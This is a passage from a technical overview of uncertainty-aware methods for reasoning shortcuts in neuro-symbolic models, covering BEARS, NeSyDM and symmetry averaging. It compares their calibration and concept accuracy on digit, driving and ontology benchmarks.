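BEARS roughly halved the calibration error for digits, to 0.37, but the digits were still much less reliable than the confidence suggested. It was uncertain about every digit except 0, which Marconato and colleagues consider the only one that the labels determine. But if one classifier reads both images, 0 + 1 = 1 also determines the 1, so some of this uncertainty may be unnecessary. The calibration error for DeepProbLog's sums on seen pairs rose slightly, from 0.02 to 0.09.

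On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58 over all concepts, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for those related to moving forward and stopping. On Kandinsky, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 label requests guided by BEARS's uncertainty estimates, but levelled off at about 75% when the requests were random. However, training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

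### Why one ordinary extractor can't express the doubt

Most neuro-symbolic systems predict each concept independently, which limits how they can mix shortcuts, as in the earlier example of the digit pairs (0,3) and (1,2). Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the label is "stop". An extractor that represented its uncertainty accurately would put half its probability on "red light only" and half on "pedestrian only". With independent outputs r and p for the two concepts, the probability of a clear road is (1 − r)(1 − p). The model predicts "stop" with certainty only if this product is zero, so r or p must equal 1, and the extractor can be unsure about at most one of the two concepts. If it sets both r and p to one half, the model predicts "go" with probability 25%.

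The 2026 overview reports a general proof by van Krieken and colleagues (2025) that, for most inference layers, a model that predicts concepts independently cannot represent uncertainty between shortcuts. BEARS avoids this problem by averaging several extractors, even though each one predicts concepts independently. One extractor can put all its probability on "red light only" and another on "pedestrian only", and a mixture of the two gives a clear road no probability. This works only if engineers average the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. If they average each concept separately and then apply the rule, the clear road gets a probability of 25% again.

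Diffusion-based predictors achieve the same with a single model. Marconato and colleagues describe NeSyDM, by van Krieken and colleagues, which starts with every concept masked and reveals them in steps. Each step predicts concepts independently of one another, given those already revealed. In the driving example, the model could first set "red light" to yes or no with equal probability. If it chose no, the next step would set "pedestrian" to yes. Revealing both in one step would bring back the original problem, because the model would predict them independently. The training loss has one part for recovering masked concepts, one for recovering masked labels and one that rewards varied concepts.

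According to the overview, NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. The engineer also doesn't have to choose an ensemble size, but NeSyDM has to generate concepts in several steps.

### Newer proposals

If the ambiguity is a known symmetry, no special training may be necessary. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, start from the set G of one-to-one relabellings of the concepts that never change the label. They average an ordinary model's predictions over all of them:

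p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | x), summed over the relabellings g in G.

Each relabelling only moves probability between combinations that share a label, so the label predictions stay exactly the same.

The test used single digits from 0 to 5, with one label for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. Permuting the digits within each label gives 1! × 2! × 3! = 12 relabellings. After averaging, the model spreads its probability evenly over the digits that share a label. The table gives averages over 20 seeds, or over four ensembles for BEARS.

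| Method | Label accuracy | Calibration error on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.996 | 0.588 |
| Averaged over relabellings | 0.996 | 0.013 |
| NeSyDM, 4 epochs | 0.993 | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, 40 epochs | 0.997 | 0.021 |
| BEARS, 5 extractors | 0.997 | 0.102 |

As Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge, the comparison favours the new method because it is given the correct relabellings in advance, while BEARS and NeSyDM have to find the ambiguity during training. The method also can't distinguish good concepts from bad ones. It would make a model that happened to learn the right digits just as uncertain as one that swapped them.

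On other tasks, the rule alone isn't enough to find all the relabellings. The even-odd swap preserves the sums of the 16 training pairs but not the sum 0 + 2, so a search for symmetries of addition would miss it. An engineer would have to include the support in the search.

Adding uncertainty can also make the concepts less accurate. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology, a formal description of classes and their relations, as the knowledge, and trains digit classifiers on facts such as "even" or "prime" instead of digit labels. With one image and up to three such facts, the plain model identified 48.1% of the digits, BEARS 50.1%, and two versions of the diffusion model 46.6% and 49.4%. These differences are well within the variation between seeds.

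In another experiment, the training data also included the fact that a second image showed the digit two places further on. The plain model then identified 96.1% of the digits. BEARS lowered this to 89.2%, and the diffusion models reached only 62.7% and 60.1%. The more cautious versions of a model can therefore be considerably less accurate when the available facts already lead the ordinary version to the right concepts.
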